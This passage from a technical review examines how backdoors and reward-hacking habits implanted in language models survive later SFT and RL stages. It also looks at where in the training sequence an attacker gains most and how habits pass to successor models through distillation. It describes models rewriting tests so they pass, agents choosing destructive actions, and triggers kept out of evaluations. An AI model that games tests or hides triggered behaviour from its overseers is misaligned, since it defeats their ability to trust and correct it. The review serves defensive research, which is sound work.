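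The planned order put calendar training first, where it could do the least harm, and job negotiations last, because other training easily damaged that skill. Its average score was 0.627, compared with 0.584 for a random order and 0.562 for an order that reversed the plan's main principles. In the reversed order, job negotiations came first, and the score for that skill ended at 0.471, about the same as before any training.

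Calendar skill, by contrast, rose in the planned run from 0.621 after its own stage to 0.758 two stages later, without further calendar training. It ended at 0.742 in the final test, compared with 0.641 when the calendar came last in the bad order. A skill trained early can therefore survive if later environments exercise it. The reported uncertainties come from repeated tests of the finished models, not repeated training, so some of the differences between orders could be due to chance.

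### Skills that faded by different amounts

*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how each skill changed from stage to stage in a fixed training order. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, then on answering questions with a search tool, then on customer service for an online shop, and finally on instruction following. The math and instruction stages used only RL. The search and shop stages began with SFT because the model first had to learn how to call the tools.

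| After | Math | Search | Shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Math | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Shop | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Each skill scored highest right after its own training stage. The final model kept 19% of the peak gain over the pretrained model in math, 63% in search and 86% in shop tasks. The skills had different amounts of later training, which explains part of the difference, but the shop stage alone caused most of the damage to math and search.

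The search score then rose from 14.6 to 33.5 without further search training. Much of the rise probably came from the instruction training, since a pretrained model that received only that training scored 26.4. On other search benchmarks, the instruction-only model did as well as the model that had gone through all four stages. At most a small part of the recovery is evidence that the old search skill had been suppressed rather than lost.

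Distillation recovered more of the lost performance. Using the search-stage model as the teacher raised the shop-stage model's search score from 14.6 to 48.4 but lowered its shop score from 34.0 to 15.8. Distilling from all four stages into the final model raised its math score from 10.2 to 21.3 and its search score from 33.5 to 45.2, while lowering its shop score by only about two points.

Wang and colleagues also took text written by the model from the math stage and checked whether later versions still ranked the same next token first. Where the math model had been nearly certain, the later versions almost always agreed. Most changes occurred in the minority of places where it had been unsure. A backdoored model may be nearly certain of its malicious command, so the command might also survive later training. But many near-certain tokens just finish a word or a common phrase, which almost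 any training would preserve.

### Why RL forgot so much in some experiments

Shenfeld and colleagues, who proposed RL's Razor, found that RL barely lowered a model's scores on old benchmarks. The results on order conflict with this less than they seem to. Shenfeld and colleagues tested general abilities the model had before the experiment. The experiments on order mostly tracked skills the model had acquired one or two stages earlier, often from a few thousand problems, and such skills may be easier to lose.

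Some of the forgetting in *ACLArena* probably came from SFT. The SFT stages typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as the RL stages, and the severe losses came in a stage that used both SFT and RL. The final stage used only RL and improved math and search. But SFT doesn't always cause severe forgetting, since the search stage also began with SFT and lowered the math score by only 2.5 points.

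*When Domains Interact* and the experiments by Cai and colleagues applied RL directly to pretrained models, so SFT can't explain the losses they found. RL had to teach these models how to lay out an answer as well as how to solve the problem, so a later stage could lower a score by changing the layout. The Nemotron models had already learned layout conventions from a large SFT dataset.

The NVIDIA researchers also chose their order to limit forgetting, and Hua and colleagues kept the checkpoint at each stage that had the best average score over the environments seen so far. *When Domains Interact* tested every order, including the bad ones. A KL penalty doesn't explain the good retention in the first Nemotron-Cascade, which used none. Models can forget little during RL when later rewards agree with earlier ones and the prompts differ, but these experiments show that they can also forget a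 great deal.

### How protecting skills could protect an implanted behavior

The studies measured skills and contained no implanted behaviors, so what follows is an inference from their results. Suppose a flawed grader in one environment suite teaches a coding agent a bad habit, and the developer, unaware of the habit, arranges the other suites to preserve coding skill. Several of the usual precautions could then preserve the habit too.

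One such precaution is to keep the prompts of different domains separate. If the later suites contain no coding tasks, q in the formula for direct correction is close to zero for a habit that appears only in coding. Putting specialized suites last has a similar effect. Software engineering is the final Nemotron-Cascade stage, so no further RL would act on a habit learned there.

Some methods protect earlier learning directly. *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) records how each training stage changed the weights and finds the main directions of that change. In later stages, it multiplies the part of an update that opposes those directions by 0.2 and the part that agrees with them by 1.2. This protects unwanted changes as well as wanted ones. Correcting a bad habit would take about five times as many steps of the same size (before scaling) if the correction directly opposed those directions.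 A narrow habit might escape this protection, though, because the method leaves out the smallest parts of each stage's change.

Distillation from earlier checkpoints could also restore a habit that later training had weakened. If the teacher has the habit and shows it on the distillation prompts, distillation will reinforce it along with the intended skill. A backdoor whose trigger is absent from those prompts could return only through shared weights.

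When the suites are mixed, the flawed suite rewards the habit until the end of training, but other suites may penalize it at the same time. For example, the flawed suite might supply 10% of the prompts and give the habit 0.2 more reward than ordinary behavior, while a sound coding suite supplies 30% and gives it 0.1 less. If the habit is equally common in both, the net effect on it is proportional to 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = −0.01, so the habit becomes rarer. If the suites ran in sequence, the result would depend on which came last.

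This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in both suites. If it can tell them apart, it may learn to show the habit only in the flawed one, as happened with Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. In their experiments, harmless training afterward worked better than mixing. This suggests that a flawed suite may do less lasting harm early in a sequence than in a mixture, though the experiments used SFT, not RL.

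Rigidity may make a model slow to pick up a bad habit from a later suite, but also slow to lose one it acquired early.

### Why skills are an imperfect proxy

Every question in a benchmark tests the skill being measured, but a backdoor appears only when its trigger is present. If one benchmark question in 10,000 contained the trigger, removing the backdoor completely would change the score by at most 0.01 percentage points. A developer comparing the benchmark scores of different training orders would therefore learn almost nothing about how each order affects a backdoor.

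Judging by how well models retain skills can make an implanted behavior look more durable than it is. Later environments often use and reward an old skill, as probably happened with the calendar skill in SocialRL, and developers pick checkpoints that retain it, but neither of these helps preserve an arbitrary malicious command.

Judging an implanted behavior by how easily models lose skills can also make it look more fragile than it is. Solving a math problem takes many correct steps and an answer in the right format, so a small change can ruin the score, while a backdoor may need only one short command. Training on new domains also interferes with old skills by changing how the model reads a problem and begins an answer, but a rare trigger may never appear in the later data.

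The results on training order probably apply better to habits without a trigger than to backdoors, because such habits are closer to skills. An agent that learned to exploit leftover files, for example, might do so in many coding tasks, and ordinary tests could detect the change if they checked how the agent reached its answers.

None of the studies reviewed here varied the order of environment suites with an implanted behavior present. A test could reuse the design of *When Domains Interact*, add a harmless marker that one suite rewards when a trigger appears, and measure the marker after every stage. Moving that suite earlier changes both the amount and the kind of training that follows it. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need runs in which that suite comes first and the number of later steps stays fixed while their domains vary.

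## What does an attacker need at each point in the training sequence?

What an attacker who controls an environment suite would need depends on where the suite falls in the training sequence, because its position determines how much training follows it. A suite is compromised if its supplier, or someone with access to the supplier's systems, has altered it to implant a behavior. That behavior reaches users only if several conditions all hold, so a developer can stop it by reliably preventing any one of them.

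Experiments support the premise that outside material can implant a behavior through RL. Guo and colleagues implanted their RL backdoor by adding 200 tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary ones, without changing the program that scored the answers. *Fox in the Henhouse* reports a similar result in RL without language models, where the outside material was a ready-made agent for the victim to practice against. That agent corrupted 3% of the training data through ordinary interactions, and at its peak the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time.

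### Conditions at each position

The table compares five positions for a compromised suite. "Last" means no training follows the suite, and "mixed" means its tasks appear in batches throughout RL. The final column shows which claims are supported by experiments and which by reasoning.

| What must hold | Before SFT | Early in RL | Late in RL | Last | Mixed | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
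| Initial strength | Enough to outlast SFT and RL | Enough to outlast most of RL | Enough to outlast a few suites | Enough to activate at release | Enough to outweigh other suites | Experiments, mostly with SFT |
| Survival | Through SFT and all of RL | Through most of RL | Through a few suites | Not needed | Against constant competition | Experiments on backdoors taught by example |
| Rewards that don't punish it | In all of RL | In most of RL | In a few suites | Not needed | In the other suites, on balance | Experiments and the formula for direct correction |
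| No trigger in later data | In SFT and RL | In most of RL | In a few suites | Not needed | In the other suites | Experiments on triggers, reasoning about position |
| Escape from final tests | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed right after the change | Needed | Mostly reasoning |

A backdoor escapes direct correction during RL if either its trigger never appears in training or the graders don't penalize the behavior. A habit without a trigger escapes only if the graders don't penalize it, so a developer can keep it from surviving by adding a suite of similar tasks whose graders do.

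Wherever an attacker's suite falls in the training sequence, it must implant the behavior, so this is the most useful condition for a developer to block. The developer can read the highest-scoring attempts from each new suite and withhold reward from actions that the task didn't need. Carefully reviewing only the final suite doesn't protect against a behavior implanted by an earlier one.

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to attacks on AI agents, looking for sets of controls that together block every path to harm. Matsuoka also warns that laboratory evidence for each step of a path does not show that anyone has completed the whole path. That warning applies here because some researchers have implanted backdoors through RL tasks and others have tracked backdoors through later training, but with different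 behaviors and models. No study described here takes one behavior from a compromised RL suite through ordinary later stages and past realistic final tests.

### Environments that supply examples for SFT

The "before SFT" column applies only if the model already has the behavior when SFT begins, for instance from an earlier RL stage. But developers also use environments to collect examples for SFT. If those examples contain the behavior, SFT teaches it instead of weakening it.

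Boisvert and colleagues had a stronger model collect examples in environments with misleading content. They then trained smaller agents on the examples and showed them the same content. The retail agent leaked data on 100% of tasks, compared with 17% without that training, and the web agent on 92%, compared with 41%.

When a compromised environment is used in this way, the behavior it implants skips the training stage most likely to erode it, and only RL follows. A developer can prevent this by collecting examples only where outsiders cannot change the content, and by discarding examples that include actions the task didn't need.

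Discarding some of the bad examples may not be enough. In another of their experiments, 80 bad examples gave an activation rate of 1%, while 100 gave 97%. A filter therefore has to bring the number of bad examples below a threshold the developer won't know in advance.

### A simple retention model

A developer can estimate how much of a behavior reaches release by multiplying its initial activation rate by the retention of each later stage:

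final rate = initial rate × ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ

Here ρ₁ is the retention of the first stage after the behavior enters the model, and ρₙ is that of the last. Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gives a retention of 0.2 for SFT and 1.0 for RL:

| When the behavior enters | Initial rate | SFT retention | RL retention | Final rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 100% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% | Measured |
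| Between SFT and RL | 100% | – | 1.0 | 100% | Calculated |
| After RL | 100% | – | – | 100% | Calculated |

The calculated rows depend on an attacker being able to reach 100% at the later points too. The row for a behavior that enters between SFT and RL also depends on RL preserving a strong backdoor as well as it preserved the one at 20%. This is plausible, since the backdoor that Boisvert and colleagues tracked through GRPO started and ended near 100%.

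With these figures, a suite's position within RL makes no difference, but an SFT stage after the suite protects the developer. A suite placed after SFT would need an initial rate of only 20% to match one that reached 100% before SFT.

An attacker's position within RL matters more if RL also erodes the behavior. In Hu and colleagues' smallest model, retention through GRPO was 0.54 with the rare-text trigger. If each of four later suites had that retention, 8.5% of the initial rate would remain, compared with 92% if each had a retention of 0.98. The retention of a single suite is unknown because the experiments measured only whole RL stages.

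### Where the model fails

Retention depends on the behavior as well as the training stage, although the model only accounts for the stage. Zhan and colleagues made a second, stronger version of their backdoor that ordinary training was less likely to erode. The trigger, the malicious command and the developer's training were the same. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the activation rate was 74% after SFT and 76% after RL, compared with 20% at both points for the original backdoor. Retention through SFT was therefore at least 0.74 instead of 0.2. The attacker in this scenario knew what kind of tasks the developer would train on but had no access to the training data.

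Two backdoors can look equally strong before SFT and still end at rates as different as 20% and 74%. If SFT lowers the internal score z (from the formula for direct correction) by the same amount for both, their initial scores need to differ by only 2.4 to produce those final rates. Initial rates of 99.995% and 99.9996% would give that difference, and a test on 100 inputs would almost certainly show 100% for both.

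The same kind of stage can also have a different retention the second time. After Zhan and colleagues' SFT left the rate at 20%, a second round of about the same length on the original data reduced it only to 17%. If retention had stayed at 0.2, the rate would have fallen to 4%. The remaining activations may come from inputs where the backdoor is strongest.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that even the ranking of backdoors by activation rate can change during later training. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued pretraining them on clean text. All the versions started this clean training with activation rates near 100%. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the more active of the two after 3,000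 steps, so an early measurement would have ranked them in the wrong order.

Stages also interact. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, SFT had a single-attempt retention of 12.8, mostly because it taught the model the format of the test. A behavior that started at 100% could not have a retention that high. Earlier training can also change how easily a later stage implants a behavior, but the formula takes the initial rate as given.

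The formula is least accurate when RL favors the behavior. It leaves out whether the behavior appears often enough during RL to earn its first rewards. The behavior Lai and colleagues studied had a retention of at least 490 on training questions (98% divided by 0.2%), but RL did not amplify a weaker trace of it.

Lai and colleagues list assumptions behind their attack, and a developer can prevent several of them from holding. The RL environment must allow outgoing network connections, the RL questions must come from public datasets, and the SFT and RL data must partly overlap.

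The retention model is still useful for planning if the developer treats its factors as uncertain. A cautious developer would set each retention factor to 1 unless tests with several deliberately implanted behaviors showed erosion, and would set it above 1 where later rewards might favor the behavior.

### Is the last position best for an attacker?

Lai and colleagues point out that RL is typically the final training stage, so what it reinforces reaches users "with no later stage to wash it out". Three of the five conditions in the table don't apply to an attacker at that stage, who only needs to implant the behavior and keep it from being caught in the final tests.

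However, implanting it may be harder there. Souly and colleagues used SFT to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Spreading the bad examples throughout the data worked better than putting them at the start or the end. Examples at the start mostly lost their effect during the clean training that followed, as the retention model would predict.

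Examples at the end of training worked well when there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate declined over the run, as it does in many training schedules, they were ineffective because the last updates were too small. Twenty examples had some lasting effect at the start of training but failed at the end, even with a constant learning rate. The researchers suspect that the clean training beforehand made the behavior harder to learn. This experiment used only SFT, but RL might show the same pattern, since a model that has already had a lot of RL can be slow to learn from new tasks.

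The results for mixed training are worse for developers. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that about the same number of bad examples still implanted the backdoor. Guo and colleagues found a similar result in RL. Their 3-billion-parameter model had a best-of-eight activation rate of 73.5% after training on the bad tasks alone and 74.4% after training on them mixed with ordinary math. Adding clean tasks therefore doesn't necessarily dilute a compromised suite. But the ordinary math tasks didn't penalize complying with harmful requests, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when other suites in the mixture do.

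The last position is also a disadvantage if the attacker needs RL to make the behavior more frequent. The behavior in Lai and colleagues' experiments would have stayed rare if it had entered at the same low rate after RL. An earlier position helps when later rewards favor the behavior.

Final tests come soonest after the last suite, but this helps the developer only to a limited extent, because tests that never include the trigger will miss a backdoor implanted at any point in training. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a hypothetical backdoor that needs two cues at once, one of which the lab's tests never contain, so testing soon after the backdoor enters the model would not reveal it.

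A recently implanted backdoor may be less precise, though. Right after Souly and colleagues implanted the German backdoor late in pretraining, the model sometimes also switched language in response to strings that resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly removed most of these false activations but weakened the backdoor only slowly. By release, an early backdoor may therefore be harder to notice than a late one, which testers are more likely to set off by accident.

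The last suite's effects are also the easiest to isolate and undo. A developer can compare the model with the checkpoint from just before the suite, and return to that checkpoint, losing only one stage of training. If the suspect suite came early, the developer has to repeat all the training after it. With mixed training, every checkpoint after the start of the run may contain some of the behavior. These advantages follow from how checkpoints work, but they help only if something makes the developer suspicious.

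The last position is therefore best for an attacker if their suite can implant a strong behavior by itself and the developer trusts the final model without comparing it with the previous checkpoint. Otherwise, mixed training may suit the attacker better, because it worked with fewer bad examples in Souly and colleagues' comparison and leaves the developer without a recent clean checkpoint.

### A supplier with suites in several stages

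The retention model covers a behavior that is implanted only once. A supplier whose suites are used in several stages could implant the behavior again after other training has weakened it, so the final rate would depend mostly on the last stage that includes the supplier's suites and the training after it.

Supplying one suite earlier in training could also make a later one more effective. In the formula for direct correction, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 for a behavior that SFT has reduced from 100% to 20%, and about 0.001 for one at 0.1%. With the same reward difference, the supplier's next suite would initially strengthen the weakened behavior about 160 times as fast as the rare one.

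That calculation rests on reasoning rather than experiment, but experiments by Sanderson and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues support the general idea. In both, RL built on what SFT had implanted. Neither group used several environment suites from one supplier.

A developer who reviews each suite separately could miss this kind of risk. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and its source. With such records, a developer could see how many stages depend on one supplier and keep at least one substantial SFT stage after that supplier's last suite. The developer should also get the final tests from someone else, because a supplier who writes both the training tasks and the tests can leave the trigger out of the tests.

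Keeping the order of the training stages confidential leaves suppliers unsure how much training follows their suites, but it does not protect against a behavior that would survive later training from most positions in the sequence.

### Repeating trusted suites at the end

A developer could train on suites from trusted sources last. A behavior from an outside suite would then have to survive at least one more stage. But if that stage is RL with retention near 1.0, as in several of the backdoor experiments, almost all of the behavior would remain.

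Repeating the same trusted tasks is probably especially weak, because a model learns little from RL on tasks it already solves. New trusted tasks are a better choice, as new examples were in Zhan and colleagues' SFT. Ideally, they would use the same tools and file layout as the outside suite, with a grader that penalizes unnecessary actions. Training on them could correct a habit directly, but not a backdoor whose trigger never appeared during that training.

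A final SFT stage on new, trusted examples may erode an implanted behavior more than RL would. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples brought the activation rate of backdoors implanted at the start of SFT close to zero. But that much SFT could also damage skills the model learned through RL, and a low activation rate might mean the backdoor is suppressed rather than removed.

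If the final stage uses a KL penalty, the developer could use a checkpoint from before training on the outside suite as the reference model, so that the penalty doesn't help preserve the implanted behavior. This works only if no earlier suite had implanted the same behavior, and the penalty would also discourage useful skills learned from the outside suite. No experiment described here tests this choice of reference model with an implanted behavior.

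Rewards from a trusted supplier can still be harmful, since even Lai and colleagues' clean RL data amplified an implanted behavior. Before running a trusted suite again, the developer should check whether a model could earn more reward in it through unwanted behavior.

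## Can a behavior learned from rewards pass to the next model?

A new model can pick up an older model's habits because developers often train it partly on text that the older model wrote. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this in a commercial product, with no attacker involved.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these as recurring expressions with little connection to what the conversation needs. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the GPT-5.1 launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when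 mentions of the creatures became much more common.

OpenAI then found that most of the goblin mentions came from an optional personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt described a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The prompt alone might have explained this, so OpenAI also looked at the training. It compared RL outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The percentage doesn't measure how much higher those outputs scored. A small difference could have been enough, since algorithms such as GRPO magnify small differences in reward, but OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used.

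OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if they had tripled from 3% to 9% of outputs with the prompt, they would also have roughly tripled without it, perhaps from 0.04% to 0.12%.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit further:

1. The reward favors playful answers, and some of the high-scoring answers mention goblins.
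2. RL makes such answers more likely, so the model mentions goblins more often in new attempts.
3. Developers reuse some of the model's outputs as examples for SFT.
4. SFT trains the model to imitate those examples, goblins included, which strengthens the habit.

The third step turns a behavior learned from rewards into one learned from examples. The habit then no longer depends on the reward, because SFT trains the model on every word of an example, whether or not that word improved the score.

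GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the habit, and its SFT data contained many examples with the two words. Other tic words included "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins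 Came Back to Haunt Us*. It only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

### What OpenAI's account establishes

OpenAI's figures show that the Nerdy reward favored creature words, that the habit also grew without the Nerdy prompt, and that GPT-5.5's SFT data contained it. They make it likely that the reward caused the habit and that the SFT data passed it on to GPT-5.5, but they don't prove either. OpenAI could have tested this by training one copy of a model on the original data and another on data without the creatures, but it reports no such experiment.

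GPT-5.5 could instead have learned its goblin habit directly from the Nerdy reward, if its own RL included that reward before OpenAI removed it. OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favored creatures, and it gives no figures for models trained after the fixes. Outside evidence is scarce too, since Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models.

A controlled experiment inspired by the case helps explain the spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used SFT to train small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and in 39% under the others. With a playful-mentor training prompt, the habit spread much less, and the gap between the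 training prompt and the others was 62 percentage points. In general, the habit spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one.

This suggests that one round of SFT under a distinctive prompt like Nerdy's would have spread goblins only a little. But Zhao and colleagues first trained some models on goblins with no system prompt, then trained them under a distinctive one. In these models, the average gap was 4.8 points instead of 63.5. Part of that reduction was automatic, because the first round had already taught the habit under every prompt, but the second round also strengthened it about equally under all of them. If goblins had entered OpenAI's general SFT data, later training under the Nerdy prompt could have spread them in the same way.

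RL can also spread a behavior to other prompts without any such preparation. In another of their experiments, a model learned through RL to cheat on programming problems under a prompt that called it a programmer. It cheated on 50% of problems under that prompt and 54% under a prompt that prohibited cheating.

### Examples that contain the behavior

Developers often train new models on the outputs of existing ones. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on responses from earlier Kimi models, and NVIDIA used earlier checkpoints as teachers for Nemotron-Cascade 2. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent that learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself. The student used every type of action its teacher used, but concentrated on fewer of them.

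Bad behaviors can pass to a student model in the same way, even when they are rare in the data. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini try to solve about 16,000 arithmetic puzzles by editing two program files, one with the puzzle and one with its test. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test so that anything would pass. The researchers kept only the attempts that passed, as developers commonly do, so the successful cheats stayed in and made up about 1.2% (roughly 190) of the 15,599 examples.

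The researchers trained other models on these examples with SFT, then used RL to reward them for passing the test. After SFT, the models almost never cheated. During RL, several began to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Without the SFT, only two of the eight models tested learned to cheat during RL. The researchers also trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating appeared most slowly with 5%, but even then Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating on about 80% of puzzles.

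The students also seem to have learned a particular way of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat from RL alone changed the puzzle's target number. Llama3.1-8B, however, hardly ever cheated, even after the same SFT and RL.

Removing examples of cheating from the training data may not be enough to stop the habit from passing to the next model. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 post, Azarbal and colleagues trained a model on outputs after removing every case of cheating, and it still became more likely to cheat. However, the remaining data still showed signs of the tendency. Half of the reasoning in it mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests.

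A similar problem can occur within RL. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that cheating emerged in four of ten runs even though a perfect detector had removed every successful cheat from training. The detector did not count failed attempts to cheat, or correct solutions that also tampered with the tests, as successful cheats, so both stayed in training and RL reinforced them.

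### Data that looks unrelated to the behavior

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, provided it started from the same base model as the teacher.

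Later studies tested more worrying behaviors. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, and added a fixed vector to another teacher's activations to make it cheat at chess. Both teachers then wrote number sequences for students. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, and the researchers discarded every plan that contained a destructive action or a word such as "remove" or "clean".

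| Behavior | Student's training data | Student's rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| French after a female name | 90,000 number sequences, with the teacher's token probabilities | 23.5% | 0.0% after male names |
| French after a female name | 4.5 million number sequences, text only | 17.0% at best, 8.5% at the end | 0.0% after male names |
| Cheating at chess | 100,000 number sequences, with the teacher's token probabilities | 58.3% | 10.9% in the untrained model |
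| Choosing a destructive action first | 64 to 245 filtered plans | 35.5% | 1.2% in the untrained model, 6.9% in a control |
| Destroying something by the end of a task | 64 to 245 filtered plans | 33.9% | 6.4% in the untrained model, 11.2% in a control |

The control model learned from a teacher that had the same training, but with reversible actions instead of destructive ones. Its results show that part of the effect on the first action came from imitating short plans that call for immediate action.

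Results varied a lot between training runs: the 35.5% is an average of three runs with rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. When Dang and colleagues had a second model check the filtered plans, it found one bad plan in 1,200, and removing that plan didn't reduce the transfer. They don't know what carried the behavior. The filter itself may have passed on information about it, because it discarded between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans and so changed which tasks the student saw.

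Subliminal learning usually fails when the student starts from a different base model than the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters. A Qwen student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27% to 44% at counting letters, while a Nemotron student trained on such answers stayed at about 10%. Dang and colleagues found that the destructive bias did pass from Llama to Qwen on average, but in one of three runs the student was less destructive than the untrained model.

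*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation. A preference for owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can match those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the preference. Another model's activations are arranged differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't give it that preference.

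The training method matters too. Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning only when they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, likewise found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights, so developers who do this may see little of it. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training but in only 13% without a system prompt, close to the original 9%.

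A test for the teacher's exact trait could also miss what the student learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes moves further toward a related trait than toward the teacher's own.

These teachers acquired their traits through prompts, SFT or steering, so the experiments don't show whether traits learned through RL pass on as easily. But a trait can pass to a student through RL. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge model with a hidden preference for one animal scored a student's lists of invented words or numbers. The student never saw any text from the judge, but GRPO on the scores moved its preference toward the judge's animal in 17 of 48 conditions. The shifts were small, and in several conditions the student's choice of animal hardly changed. Judges from another model family had no detectable effect.

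### Habits that remain in stored data

If a developer removes a habit from a model's weights but keeps text the model wrote earlier, later SFT on that text can teach the habit again. Returning to an older checkpoint doesn't help if the developer then trains it on the same text. Preference data and judge models built from the old model could also preserve the habit.

A simple calculation shows how a habit could grow or fade from one model to the next. Let x be the share of the current model's outputs that contain the habit, and s the share of the next model's SFT examples that come from those outputs. Filtering removes a share f of the examples with the habit, and RL then multiplies the habit's rate by m. If the other examples are free of the habit and the new model reproduces the rate in its SFT data, then

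next model's rate ≈ m × s × (1 − f) × x

With s = 0.5, m = 3 and no filtering, the rate grows by half with each new model. Without the reward, m = 1 and the rate halves with each new model. But if all the examples come from the previous model, removing the reward only keeps the rate from growing, and the behavior stays until someone filters the data.

RL can make a habit far more than three times as common. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, cheating appeared in 1.2% of the SFT examples for Qwen2.5-7B and, after RL, in 96% of the model's attempts, an 80-fold increase. By this formula, a filter would have to remove nearly 99% of the cheating examples to keep the next model from cheating more often than its teacher.

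Backdoors are less likely to spread in this way. If the prompts a developer uses to generate data never include the trigger, the generated text contains no examples of the behavior, and only subliminal learning could pass it on. The French backdoor did partly pass to the next model. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive mainly when a trigger phrase was present, but its students did not inherit this behavior, perhaps because the teacher had learned it only weakly.

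## How can a developer check for and remove a behavior that has survived?

A developer can examine the checkpoints saved during training and the transcripts from RL, which may reveal a behavior and the training stage that introduced it. Removing the behavior is usually harder, unless the developer still has a checkpoint from before the model learned it.

### Testing at every stage boundary

The simplest check is to give the same prompts to the checkpoints from before and after each training stage and compare how often the unwanted behavior appears. A jump in the rate suggests that the stage in between is responsible. Testing only before RL isn't enough, because RL on clean data can make a nearly absent behavior common. It also helps to test during a long RL stage. Lai and colleagues point out that by the time their models' calls to the outside server became noticeable, an attacker could already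 have collected much of the training data.

Random tests are a poor way to find rare behavior. If a behavior appears on a share p of inputs, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests requires (1 − p)^n to be 0.05 or less, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a behavior that appears on 1 in 10,000 inputs, n is about 30,000 tests. The developer should expect the behavior to appear only about three times in those tests and has to recognize it at least once. Yet in a product that handles a million requests a day, it would appear about 100 times a day.

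A targeted test needs far fewer attempts. Suppose a trigger occurs in one input in 5,000 and produces the behavior half the time, which also gives an overall rate of 1 in 10,000. A tester who puts the trigger in every prompt has a 97% chance of seeing the behavior within five tests. If the trigger is an odd string that never occurs in ordinary prompts, no number of tests on random ordinary prompts will reveal the behavior.

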